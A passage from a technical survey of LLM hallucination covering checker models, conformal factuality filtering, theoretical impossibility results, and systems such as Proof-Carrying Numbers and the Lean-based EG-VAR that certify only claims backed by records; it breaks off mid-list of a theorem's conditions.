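A second model can check the first one's answer against a source. If the first model is wrong 5% of the time and the checker independently misses one error in ten, undetected errors remain in 0.5% of answers. But models often learn from similar text and so make similar mistakes. If the checker misses all of the fifth of errors that both models make, and a tenth of the rest, undetected errors remain in 1.4% of answers.

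Prior override also affects checkers. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that models grading answers can let their own knowledge override the reference answer they were given. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that more reasoning makes hallucination detectors more accurate overall but can reduce the share of hallucinations they catch at critical settings. In Chen and colleagues' tests, small programs trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or beat language models while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

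### Conformal factuality

None of these methods puts a ceiling on the error rate. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* adapts one from statistical learning theory. With high probability, the true rate is at most the observed rate plus a penalty of about √(*K*/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of labelled answers and *K* measures how far training moved the model from a starting assumption. With 10,000 labelled answers, a *K* of 20,000 makes the penalty 100%, so the ceiling is useless. For a model with billions of parameters, *K* could easily be much larger.

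Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, avoid this problem by treating the model as a black box and deleting doubtful claims from its answers. Their method adapts conformal prediction, a general technique for attaching error guarantees to predictions. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Collect *n* questions like those the system will face, have the model answer them, and split each answer into single claims.
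2. Score each claim for confidence. One way is to generate five more answers to the same question and count how many contain the claim.
3. Have people label each claim true or false. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or −1 if every claim is true. Deleting every claim with that score or lower would leave only true ones.
4. Choose an acceptable error level α. Sort the *n* recorded scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
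5. For each new question, delete the claims that score at or below the cut-off.

The result is that

P(at least one remaining claim is false) ≤ α.

Suppose there are 19 labelled answers and α is 10%. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the cut-off is the 18th lowest score. If that score is 3, the system keeps only claims that appeared in four or five of the extra answers.

We can prove this by supposing that we also record the score of the highest-scoring false claim in the new answer. If the new question is of the same kind as the 19 old ones, that score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It is therefore at or below the cut-off at least 18 times out of 20, and in those cases the system deletes every false claim.

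The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are random, but the system would then have to delete far more true claims to meet it.

Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections. For biographies, removing about half the claims raised the share of answers with no false claim from about 25% to 80%. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 points, and on mathematics problems, removing about a tenth raised it by a similar amount.

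The ceiling applies to whole answers, so at α = 10% one answer in ten may still contain a false claim. It is also an average over questions and over possible sets of labelled answers. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data at random, using half to set the cut-off and half to test it, and the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A company that labels one small set could easily exceed its chosen error level.

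### When new questions differ from the old ones

The guarantee depends on exchangeability (*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, 2024). The labelled questions and answers must be statistically interchangeable with the new ones, as if somebody had shuffled them together. A cut-off based on questions about GDP may not hold for questions about drug doses, or even for questions about GDP after the developer changes the model.

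*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) applies a conformal method to the steps of a calculation. The target was to let errors through 5% of the time, but a cut-off set on arithmetic exercises let them through 14.8% of the time on word problems. When Chen and colleagues set cut-offs using claims from GPT-4 and applied them to a smaller model's answers, the share of fully correct answers could also fall short of the target, especially in mathematics.

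Chen and colleagues also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, which again pushed results below the target. Including such claims in the labelled set restored the guarantee if they made up a large enough share of it, but left many more answers empty. An attacker who can influence what the model reads could presumably do the same deliberately, so a conformal bound offers little protection against adversarial questions.

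Other recent work tries to make the filtered answers more useful. Deleting a step from an argument can leave the next step without support, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) develops an adaptive filter for long answers. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) draws whole answers from those in which the model has high confidence, instead of deleting claims afterwards. This method stays close to the target error level and produces more useful answers than filtering, particularly when claims depend on one another.

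### As the permitted error approaches zero

With 19 labelled answers and α = 5%, the cut-off is the highest of the 19 recorded scores. If just one of those answers contains a false claim that appeared in all five extra answers, the cut-off is 5 and the system deletes everything. At α = 1%, the cut-off would be the 20th-lowest score, but there are only 19, so the only safe choice is again to delete everything.

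In general, the ceiling α can't be lower than 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of labelled answers. A ceiling of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 labelled answers, and no finite number is enough for a ceiling of zero. Even with many labels, lowering α moves the cut-off towards the score of the most convincing falsehood in the set. Chen and colleagues found that strict ceilings produced many empty answers, which count as correct under the usual measure of factuality because they contain no false claims.

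Better confidence scores would allow stricter levels while deleting fewer claims. But as long as a false claim can score as high as any true one, a setting that removes every false claim also removes every true one. To do better, a system needs evidence about the claim itself, such as the 2024 entry in the national accounts.

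## Arguments that hallucination cannot be eliminated

Conformal filtering cannot lower the upper bound on errors to zero, and several papers argue more broadly that no method can eliminate hallucination. These papers define hallucination differently and make different assumptions about the model, so their proofs rule out different things.

### Facts that appear once in training

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a model trained to predict text will make up some kinds of fact even if all its training text is true. One example is a sentence saying that someone had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People post many true sentences like this, so a good predictor gives such sentences, as a group, a fair amount of probability. But the training text doesn't show which of the unseen sentences are true, and nearly all the possible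 ones are false.

Kalai and colleagues extended this result by relating the task of writing text to the easier task of judging it. Suppose that half of a set of test strings are valid strings from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a string if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The bound is

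err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model's output is an error, err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of test strings that the judge misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"), and |V| is the number of valid strings. The term δ is the difference between the probability that the model produces a string the judge accepts and the probability that the source of the training text produces one.

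The judge can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a fraction of the errors, the model must produce errors at least that often, because each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|. If it rejects some valid strings, part of the source's probability lies outside A, and the model must put the same amount there, to within δ. Each rejected string has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the model's probability outside A goes to errors. Valid strings and errors each make up half of the test, so the two mistake rates add up to 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub>.

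The table applies the bound to one person's birthday, assuming that the training source always gives the date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know".

| Model | err<sub>iiv</sub> | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all 365 dates equal probability | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always gives the right date | 0% | 0 | None | 0% |
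| Always answers "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | None | 0% |

A model that hasn't learned the date but gives one as often as the source does is almost always wrong. If the model abstains instead, it makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound because δ is then at its maximum.

Kalai and Vempala estimate how often a model lacks the fact it needs by using a rule that goes back to Alan Turing. The rule is that the share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new to the model. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model, one that has had only pretraining, to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

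The exact theorem subtracts some correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E|<sub>min</sub> − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *N* is the number of training examples, sr is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and |E|<sub>min</sub> is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. If sr is 20% and δ is zero, the bound for birthdays is about 19% with a billion training examples, but only about 8% with a million. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm with a δ of zero whose error rate in the first case is at most about 20%, so the bound can't be improved much.

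This bound is weak for a headline figure such as Philippine growth in 2024, which many documents repeat. It matters more for the growth rate of one province, which, like an obscure birthday, may be printed in a single report. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that tend to appear more than once in training, or about systematic facts such as sums. They also see no clear statistical reason for errors when a model works from a supplied document, because software that can check an answer against the document can filter out mistakes.

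A model of the wrong kind can still fail on an easy pattern. Kalai and colleagues consider old trigram models, which predict each word from only the previous two. Such a model has to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so if the model continues with "her mind" in a share *p* of cases and "his mind" in the rest, its error rate averaged over the two sentences is (1 − *p*)/2 + *p*/2, which is always one half. This bound needs no assumption about δ, because the model can't abstain. A newer kind of model does not have this problem.

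### The assumption of calibration

Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a measure of miscalibration, in the sense of whether a model produces certain strings as often as the training text does. This differs from the kind of calibration that compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. A model that abstains whenever its confidence is low can have confidence that perfectly matches its accuracy and still have a large δ.

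Pretraining tends to make δ small. It penalizes a model for giving low probability to real text, and if δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of all the strings in A up or down together could reduce the penalty. Post-training optimizes for other objectives and can make δ larger again. OpenAI's charts for its older model GPT-4, which both papers reproduce, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after post-training.

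Neither paper claims that hallucination is inevitable for all language models. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result that way. Kalai and colleagues say it is inevitable only for base models, and they give as a counterexample a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can answer "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8", and it says "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is right, the program never makes an error. By their own bound its δ must be large, which means that it imitates ordinary text badly, but it doesn't need to imitate text to answer questions.

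Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model can avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. They found that in Kalai and Vempala's setting it can't. They say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements missing from its training data, and they prove that a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates. Let *K* be the largest possible number of true statements, *U* the number of statements missing from the training data, and *g* the share of the model's output that consists of such statements. For a chance of failure *c* between *K*/*U* and 1, the probability is at least 1 − *c* that false statements make up at least

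*g* × (1 − *K*/(*cU*))

of the output. If at most a million statements are true, a billion are missing from the training data and *g* is 10%, then there is at least a 95% chance that 9.8% or more of the output is false.

The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, since "3 + 8 = 11" is more likely to be true than "3 + 8 = 12" even if the training data contains neither. The proof also treats a statement as true only if the source could have produced it, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it states a fact that Wikipedia lacks. The database in the database-and-calculator program is consistent with the result because it never produces a new statement. The result does not cover the calculator, which produces new statements by a method that makes them true.

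Das and Srivastava also tested simple word-sequence models on about 2,350 customer reviews and found that hallucination rates closely followed innovation rates. However, the raters only judged whether each output could be a review, so the experiment provides little evidence about factual claims.

### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, base their argument on what programs can compute rather than on statistics. They represent the truth as a function *f* with exactly one correct output for each input. Under their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, it gives the wrong output for at least one input.

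The proof starts from an endless list of models that a program could print one after another. The list can include all current models, with a separate row for each stage of each model's training. The table shows three of these rows, with answers to three numerical questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **5** | 5 | 8 |
| Model B | 6 | **4** | 8 |
| Model C | 6 | 5 | **7** |
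| Truth under the first rule | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Truth under the second rule | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Under the first rule, the correct answer to each question is the bold answer on the diagonal plus 1. Model A is then wrong on Question 1, Model B on Question 2, Model C on Question 3, and so on for every model on the list. More training doesn't help, because the further-trained version has its own row and diagonal entry.

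Under the second rule, the correct answer to each question is the largest answer from the diagonal upwards, plus 1. This makes Model A wrong on every question, Model B wrong from the second question onwards, and Model C wrong from the third onwards, so each model makes infinitely many errors. Xu and colleagues then apply the argument to a list containing a single model to show that, for any model, there is some truth about which it hallucinates, however long it is trained.

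They conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real language models, because their formal world is part of the real one. The mathematics is sound, but this conclusion doesn't follow from it. The truth about Question 1 is 6 only because Model A answered 5, whereas Philippine growth in 2024 doesn't depend on any model's answer. The theorem shows that every model would be wrong if the truth were different in some way, which doesn't mean that every model is wrong about the actual truth. Because *f* is computable, there is a program, though not one on the list, that answers every question in the table correctly.

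Xu and colleagues mention a problem that nobody designed to defeat a model, which is deciding whether one statement in first-order logic, a standard formal language, follows from another. Computer scientists have long known that no program can answer yes or no correctly in every case. This is a better reason to expect errors than a problem designed to cause them, but it applies only to a system that has to answer.

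The definition of *f* does not allow for abstention. If the correct output is "5.7%", then "I don't know" is a hallucination, and so is "5.7 percent". Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that if a model answers any question outside its training data, it will hallucinate in some formal world. But the truth in that world is again chosen to contradict the model's answer.

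The theorem also assumes that the model learns about *f* only from examples of inputs and outputs. Xu and colleagues call it "inapplicable" to models that use external knowledge such as databases. This is because the proof fixes the model's answers and then changes the truth. If a system reads its answers from an accurate record, changing the truth about Philippine growth to 6% also changes the record, so the system answers 6%. Xu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether such systems can scale to real tasks.

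These results do rule out the popular hope that a model could remove all its own errors by reasoning longer or checking its work. A model that checks itself is still a single computable model, and so is a committee of models, so the theorem applies to both under the same assumptions about *f*.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Even where the diagonal argument applies, infinitely many errors can be very rare in use. Suppose that users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that answers only the first twenty questions correctly is wrong on infinitely many others, but those make up less than one in a million of the questions users ask.

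Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, use this fact to answer Xu and colleagues. They first prove a stronger version of the negative result, in which a question may have several acceptable answers and a single truth makes every model hallucinate. They then prove that, whatever the truth is and however users choose their questions, some training method makes the probability of hallucination as small as desired, given enough training examples that are all correct and drawn from the same distribution as users' later questions.

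The method is rote learning. The program stores every question and answer it sees, and returns an empty string for any other question. It works because long questions are rare and, with enough data, nearly all the short ones appear in training. The amount of data needed can be enormous. With 26 letters and a space, there are over 200 trillion possible strings of ten characters, and most questions are longer than that. Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend the method, but they show that without further assumptions about language, no other method needs much less data in the worst case.

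They conclude that when hallucination causes trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limit described by the diagonal argument. This is convincing for a system that answers familiar kinds of questions, but less so if an attacker picks the questions. Making hallucination very unlikely also reduces it without eliminating it.

A small change to the rote learner eliminates hallucination in a narrow sense. When it has no memorized answer, the program returns an empty string, which counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be an acceptable answer. If the program instead replies "I don't know", and the evaluator counts that as an abstention, it never makes a false assertion, because every answer it gives comes from correct training data. More data then increases its coverage instead of reducing its error rate.

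### Abstaining without losing coverage

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks how much a system can answer if it may abstain but must never be wrong. Imamura shows that for some sets of yes-or-no questions, any program that always finishes must either abstain on a question in the set or give a wrong answer to some question, whether in the set or outside it.

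A standard example is the question of what a computer program prints when it runs on its own text. Suppose a system has to answer correctly whenever the result is 0 or 1, and may abstain otherwise, such as when the program runs forever. Somebody can then write a program Q that takes the text of any program and asks the system this question about it. Q prints 1 if the system answers "0", and prints 0 if the system answers "1" or abstains. When Q runs on its own text, it asks the system about Q itself, so an answer of "0" or "1" is wrong because Q prints the other digit. If the system abstains, Q prints 0, so the system failed to answer a question it had to answer.

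This argument doesn't prove that the system must make a false assertion, because the system can abstain on Q. Abstaining does reduce its coverage.

Imamura's own example is a formal theory to which Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies, such as ordinary arithmetic with addition and multiplication. In such a theory, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof, and some have neither. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every statement with a proof and "no" to every statement with a disproof, even if it may give any answer or abstain on the rest.

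A program could search for a proof and a disproof of a statement at the same time and answer when it finds one. It would never be wrong and would eventually settle every statement that has a proof or disproof, but it would run forever on the others. With a time limit, it would always finish, abstaining if it had found neither. Raising the limit would let it settle more statements without introducing errors.

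The obstacle also disappears for simpler theories, such as Imamura's example of Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. An algorithm can settle every statement in this theory. Xu and colleagues list the same theory as prone to hallucination because some statements take an astronomically long time to settle. The two papers don't conflict, since a program that runs out of time can abstain. Imamura adds that the existence of an algorithm that settles every statement doesn't show whether a deployed language model will answer correctly, and that the theorem doesn't estimate hallucination rates.

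### Combining partial knowledge

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the obstacle inside the model. The paper treats the model's internal components as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and some influence on the answer. An ideal way of combining them would have four properties:

- Truthfulness: no component can gain by misreporting what it knows.
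- Conservation: the components' credits and charges add up to zero, so that combining them creates no unearned confidence.
- Participation: no component with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- Optimality: the answer is the best one that the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves that the four properties can't all hold when the components' knowledge is "contested", which roughly means that they all hold the same relevant fact and compete to assert it. Suppose two components both hold the fact that growth was 5.7%. In a simple version of the model, the combining rule owes a credit of 0 if neither reveals the fact and 1 if either or both do. To keep the components truthful, the side payments that cover this credit must have two parts, each depending only on a different component's report. If the parts add up to 0 when neither reports and to 1 when either reports alone, they must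 add up to 2 when both report. But the credit owed is then only 1, so the payments don't equal the credit.

An unbalanced account doesn't make the answer false. Karpowicz says so and defines hallucination as excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer. A second theorem, about averaging probabilities, illustrates this. Suppose the correct figure is 5.7%, and one component gives it a probability of 90% and another 50%, for an average of 70%. Karpowicz scores each probability by its negative logarithm, which is lower for better predictions. The two components score 0.11 and 0.69, which average 0.40, but the combined probability of 70% scores 0.36. Karpowicz counts the gap of 0.04 as excess confidence, even though the answer is correct. There is no gap if the components agree.

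A third theorem finds a similar gap in a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. But the size of this gap depends on how the analyst divides the model into components, a choice that doesn't affect the output. Karpowicz accepts that the gap reflects this choice and can't by itself show that an answer lacks support.

The first theorem also has exceptions. It does not apply if honesty has to benefit a component only on average, rather than regardless of what the other components do. Nor does it apply if one available response expresses all of the relevant truth. A question with a single figure as its answer seems to fall under this second exception, so the theorem probably has little bearing on looking up a growth rate.

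Karpowicz distinguishes certifying that a claim is true from checking that evidence supports it. In the worst case, no signal inside a model can certify that a claim is true. But a program can check whether an answer goes beyond what a body of evidence implies, provided that someone outside the model has authorized the evidence and it meets certain conditions.

### Learning from true examples alone

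Another line of theory studies what an algorithm can learn if it sees only valid text and nobody corrects it. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, describe the basic game, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced. An opponent secretly picks a "language", meaning a set of valid strings, from a known collection and reveals its members one by one. After each one, the algorithm must produce a valid string that the opponent hasn't revealed. The algorithm succeeds if it stops making errors after some finite time.

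Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can succeed for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose each language consists of the multiples of some number, and the opponent first reveals 12. The algorithm can reply with 24, 48, 96 and so on, skipping any that the opponent has revealed. These replies are valid whether the language is the multiples of 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12, so the algorithm never makes an error, although it never identifies the language.

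It also leaves out most of the language. If the valid strings are the even numbers, repeated doubling misses nearly all of them. Later work by Kleinberg and Wei produced an algorithm that covers at least half of the target language in the long run, which is the best possible in the worst case. Kalai and colleagues summarize related results showing that, for many collections of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or miss some valid text.

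Panigrahi and colleagues study uncountable collections of languages. For any error rate above zero, they construct a collection for which that rate is the lowest any algorithm can achieve. For another collection, an opponent can stop any algorithm from ever producing a valid string. Hallucination is unavoidable in these cases. But programs can define only countably many languages, so uncountable collections must include languages that no program could define. It seems unlikely that official statistics would need such a language.

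The positive result is weaker than it sounds because, in general, nothing signals when the errors have stopped, so a user can't tell whether an output came before or after the last error. The game also includes no questions, so an algorithm can succeed by producing valid strings without having to answer anything.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies detection in a similar game. The detector receives true statements one by one and can check whether the model would produce any particular statement. It must eventually settle on the correct verdict about whether the model produces anything false. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible for exactly those collections of languages in which a learner could identify the true language from examples, and few collections meet this condition.

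Suppose the true statements are "Company 1 is on the register", "Company 2 is on the register" and so on, either up to some last number or forever. A model asserts all of them. As the true statements arrive in order, the detector must at some point judge that the register is endless and the model is right, or it would fail on an endless register. Suppose it does so after Company 500, and the opponent then only repeats the first 500 statements. The detector has to change its verdict, because the register may end at Company 500. The opponent then presents Company 501 and can continue like this forever, so the detector never settles on a verdict.

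Karbasi and colleagues instead illustrate the difficulty with multiples of a number, but detection is possible in that case. The opponent must eventually reveal the smallest number in the language, and that number identifies the language.

In the register example, labelling the single statement "Company 501 is on the register" as false would be enough for the detector to identify the model's claim about Company 501 as a hallucination. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every countable collection if each possible statement eventually arrives with a label of true or false. No team of experts could label every possible statement, so the theorem supports the use of human feedback only in principle. The negative theorem is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It rules out reliably judging a whole model from true examples alone, but it doesn't rule out checking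 one claim against a record. A complete register even supplies the missing negative evidence, because any company that isn't in it isn't registered.

### A system that answers only from records

The program described earlier copies official growth rates from a table and otherwise abstains. If each question reaches it in a fixed form that specifies the entity, quantity, period, unit and source, it can guarantee that every figure it displays matches the table. None of these theorems contradicts that guarantee, because the program doesn't imitate training text, have to answer every question, or have to guess the table's contents from examples.

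The program could answer many more questions than the table has entries. It could also calculate changes, averages and rankings from the rows, since each takes a limited number of steps. It could even accept infinitely many different questions, as a calculator does. Imamura's limit would matter only if users could submit arbitrary programs as questions and expected an answer whenever one exists. The program could then remain sound by abstaining after a time limit.

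The theorems leave more room for error before the lookup, in the step that turns a question such as "How fast did the Philippines grow last year?" into the fixed form. This step is called formalization, and a language model usually does it. No table lists the intended meaning of every possible sentence, so the argument that the lookup is reliable doesn't extend to formalization. The diagonal argument doesn't prove that formalization must fail on questions people really ask, and Suzuki and colleagues' result suggests that failures could become very rare, but neither shows that they can be eliminated.

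The program can limit the damage by showing the full question it answered alongside the answer, such as "GDP growth at constant prices, calendar year 2024: 5.7%". A user who meant the fourth quarter can then see the mismatch.

The guarantee also doesn't cover misprints in the table or anything a language model adds to the figure, such as a reason for the growth. The statistical argument may apply to these additions.

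The theorems also don't determine how much coverage such a system loses, which depends on what people ask. Visitors to a statistics office's website may mostly want figures in its tables, so a program that abstains on everything else could still answer most of their questions. The same program would be nearly useless as a general chatbot, because it would abstain on almost every question.

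## Systems that certify only supported claims

The program that copies growth rates from a table needs each question in a fixed form. Since 2025, researchers have built systems that use a language model to handle ordinary questions, even though the model will sometimes be wrong. The model can write any claim, but only a separate, much simpler program can label a claim "verified".

The approach resembles proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997. Software from an unknown author comes with a proof that it is safe to run, and the computer checks the proof before running the software. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the checker can be a small program that people can inspect, even if a huge and unreliable program produced the proof.

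### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Solatorio's Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN) applies this approach to single figures. The demonstration in the paper starts with a question about Philippine GDP growth in 2024:

1. The model requests the figure from a World Bank database, which returns a record containing the country, the year, the value and an identifier, 0328.
2. The chat software saves its own copy of the record straight from the database's reply, so nothing the model writes can change it.
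3. The model writes an answer. Its instructions require it to enclose every number from the database in a tag that names the record, here 0328.
4. Before the answer appears on screen, a checking program finds the record with that identifier and compares the two numbers under a matching rule, such as exact equality or rounding to one decimal.
5. The program marks the number according to the result.

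The program labels a number "verified" if it matches the record identified by its tag, and readers can point at the mark to see the record's details. If the number doesn't match, or the record doesn't exist, the program labels the number "flagged" and shows a warning. A number without a tag is "bare" and appears as ordinary text, even if it is correct, because the program has nothing to compare it with.

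Solatorio proves that PCN is sound, meaning that the program labels a number verified only if some record matches it under the chosen rule. PCN is also fail-closed, so a number counts as unverified if its tag is missing or invalid, or if the match fails. Both proofs are short because the program gives the label only after a successful match. The results are useful because they hold for any model. A worse model, or one an attacker has manipulated, may produce more unverified numbers, but it can't get the label for a number that matches no record.

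A model can't certify a claim by typing a tick or the word "verified" into its answer. But a reader might mistake a typed tick for the real mark, so the interface needs a badge that ordinary text can't imitate.

Citations give weaker assurance than certification. Solatorio's World Bank blog post *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* points out that a link shows where a number supposedly came from but doesn't prove that the source contains it. The post also argues that average accuracy rates are little help to a policymaker or journalist who needs to know whether a particular number is right.

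PCN can verify a number only if the model tags it. Solatorio writes that early experiments suggest "reasonable recall" but gives no figure. PCN also covers only numbers with their own record. If a model subtracts 5.5 from 5.7 and writes that growth rose by 0.2 percentage points, no record contains the 0.2, so PCN cannot verify it. Solatorio proposes extending PCN to ratios and totals by having the program repeat the calculation from the records.

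### A verified number in a false sentence

PCN's matching rules ignore the country and year in a record, so a verified number can appear in a false sentence. "The Philippine economy grew by 5.5% in 2024" passes if the model links the 5.5 to the 2023 record, and "The economy shrank by 5.7% in 2024" passes if it links the 5.7 to the 2024 record.

This is consistent with the soundness result, which concerns only the match between a number and a record. A reader who pointed at the mark might notice that the record was for 2023, but many readers probably wouldn't look, because they would assume from the mark that someone had already checked. Solatorio similarly warns that users may take the badge as a guarantee of the whole answer.

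Printing the record's description beside each number would make a mismatch between the record and the sentence easier to see. A stricter design would have the program write the whole sentence from the record. That would keep the sentence from giving the wrong year, but the answers would read like table entries.

### Use at the World Bank

The World Bank has since built PCN into Data360 Chat, a chatbot for its development statistics. According to the World Bank's *Data AI Chatbot*, other organizations can run the same software on their own databases, with PCN as an option. The open-source code for Solatorio's protocol includes a module for Data360 that reads each record's identifier, value, area and period. A future version could therefore compare the area and period with the sentence around the number.

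The World Bank's user guide, *Data analysis (Data360)*, describes two badges, verified and unverified, and warns that PCN "is not legal or audit sign-off". It also advises users to confirm the definitions of growth rates and other derived measures. Definitions matter because a verified 8.8% for the Philippines would be growth at current prices, which isn't adjusted for inflation. The World Bank's *The problem PCN addresses* suggests further uses in finance, medical statistics and law, but names no organizations that use PCN in these ways.

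### Checking a whole claim

PCN can't verify that Philippine services grew faster than industry, because no single record contains the comparison. Ren's EG-VAR (Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning), published in July 2026, can certify comparisons, counts, sums, averages and rankings. Ren has tested it only on questions about single tables, but expects the design to work for databases and other structured sources.

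EG-VAR relies on Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows Lean's rules, whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it.

Proofs in Lean can use axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. Lean has a few standard ones, and users can add their own. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual warns that Lean can't check whether new axioms are consistent, and shows that a single false axiom is enough to prove 2 = 5. Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, so people can inspect them.

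EG-VAR has to add axioms because no mathematical argument can establish what a table contains. Most of its design controls which axioms a proof can use.

### The four layers of EG-VAR

The bottom layer is a set of tools, each an ordinary program that runs one kind of query on a table, such as looking up a cell, adding up a column or finding the row with the largest value. The runtime, the Python program that coordinates the system, records each query, its source and its result. Only the runtime can create these records.

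A query result is a statement about cells, such as "the largest number in this column is in row 12". A second layer of rules turns such results into statements about the world. For a table of populations, one rule specifies that the column headed "country (or dependent territory)" names the place each row describes. Ren calls these rules "lifts", and they are axioms in Lean. The population table has 63 lifts. Someone has to prepare the lifts once for each table, and they can then be reused for every later question about it.

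If a table has no rule for some kind of claim, Lean can't prove the claim and the system abstains. Ren describes a question that required adding up the top few rows of a table that had no rule for such totals. EG-VAR abstained, while a model with the same tools but no proof requirement ran the wrong calculation but gave the expected answer by luck.

The third layer is the Lean kernel. EG-VAR defines an object called verified evidence for a claim. The basic rule for creating it, `mkVerified`, requires a recorded tool result. Ren describes this rule as the only way to create verified evidence, but in a technical appendix, a recorded result and an interpretation rule can also produce it directly, so both ways require a recorded result.

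The grades of evidence below verified are supported, plausible and speculative. The system can downgrade evidence but never upgrade it, so a conclusion can't have a higher grade than its weakest premise. Common sense contributed by a model enters as plausible at best and can't later become verified.

The top layer is the language model, which EG-VAR treats as untrusted. The model translates the question into Lean, requests queries, and proposes an answer with a proof. The runtime inserts the proof at a fixed place in a file and writes the rest of the file itself, which is meant to stop the model from adding axioms. If the kernel rejects the proof, the model receives the error message and can try again. After a set number of steps without an accepted proof, the system abstains.

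### The largest crater

Ren illustrates the process with the question "Which crater has the largest diameter?", asked about a table of lunar craters. In Lean, the question becomes a goal that is roughly equivalent to this:

Find a name *e* and a value *v*, with verified evidence that the largest entry under "diameter (km)" is *v* and belongs to *e*.

A proof of this goal has to supply a name and value, not just show that some crater must be the largest, so the system can read the answer directly from the proof.

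1. The model requests the row with the largest value in the "diameter (km)" column, along with that row's entry in the "name" column.
2. The tool runs the query and returns "cleopatra" and 78.
3. The runtime records two facts about cells. The largest diameter in the table is 78, in a particular row, and the name in that row is "cleopatra".
4. A rule for this table specifies that the "name" column identifies the crater in each row. Together with the two facts, it gives the statement that Cleopatra has the largest diameter, 78 km.
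5. The model proposes "cleopatra" as the answer, with a short proof that applies the rule.
6. The kernel checks the proof, and the system publishes the name it contains.

In this example, the Lean goal was prepared before the test. In normal use, a language model writes the goal and can make mistakes before the proof begins. For example, if a table also listed depths, "largest" could mean deepest, and a proof about diameters would answer the wrong question.

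Suppose the model instead answered "Clavius", a lunar crater over 200 km across that it might have learned about in training. The kernel would reject the proof because the recorded result contains "cleopatra". This check stops prior override, but the certified answer is true only of the table, so someone who wanted to know the largest crater on the Moon would get a false answer with a valid proof.

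Questions that combine several figures work in the same way. Ren also uses a table of Spanish Inquisition tribunals to ask how many more executions, in person and in effigy, Córdoba had than Valencia. Four queries return 17, 19, 2 and 0. The Lean goal includes the equation

answer = (17 + 19) − (2 + 0) = 34,

with the four numbers left blank until the tools fill them in. A model that forgot the executions in effigy could not complete the proof.

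### The two theorems

Ren's Theorem 3.1, titled "No unsupported VERIFIED outputs", has two conditions. One is that the system has returned the verdict VERIFIED along with a Lean file, a log of tool results and a list of the steps taken. The other is that the Lean file is "whitelist-compliant", which means that every axiom behind the proof belongs to one of these groups:

- EG-VAR's own fixed Lean library
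- three standard Lean axioms
- axioms that the runtime wrote to record tool results
- the approved interpretation rules for that source

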